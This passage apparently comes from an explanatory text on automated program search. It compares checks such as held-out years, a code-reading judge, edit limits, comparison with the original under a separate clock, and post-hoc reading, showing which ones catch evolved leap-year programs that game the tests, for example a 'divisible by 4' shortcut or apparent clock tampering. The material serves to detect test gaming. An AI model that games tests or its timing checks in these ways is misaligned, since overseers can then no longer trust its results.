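| Ten random held-out years | Caught 7% of the time | Caught 7% of the time | Caught 94% of the time | Missed |
| Judge that reads the code | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |
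| Edits only inside the function | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the function can't reach the clock |
| Comparison with the original, with a clock in a separate process | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Deleting conditions before the search | Shows that speed outweighs the error | Shows that a test is missing | Missed | Missed |
| Reading the winner afterwards | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |

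If Deb's rules replaced a plain gate, the "divisible by 4" program in the first column would rank below every program that passes all ten tests, no matter how fast it runs. It would still rank above a program that passes eight, so the search could build on it by adding the missing condition.

The held-out row would improve if the programmer chose the years with the leap-year rule in mind. A hidden test that includes all four century years of a 400-year cycle would always catch the "divisible by 4" program.

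A judge would probably do well here because the leap-year rule is well known, but with a new cache policy, neither a model nor a person can tell in advance what the right code looks like.

The comparison with the original covers a full 400-year cycle, so it shows whether a rewrite is correct for all years. A program that stored all 400 answers and looked up each year's place in the cycle would rightly pass, because it would be correct.
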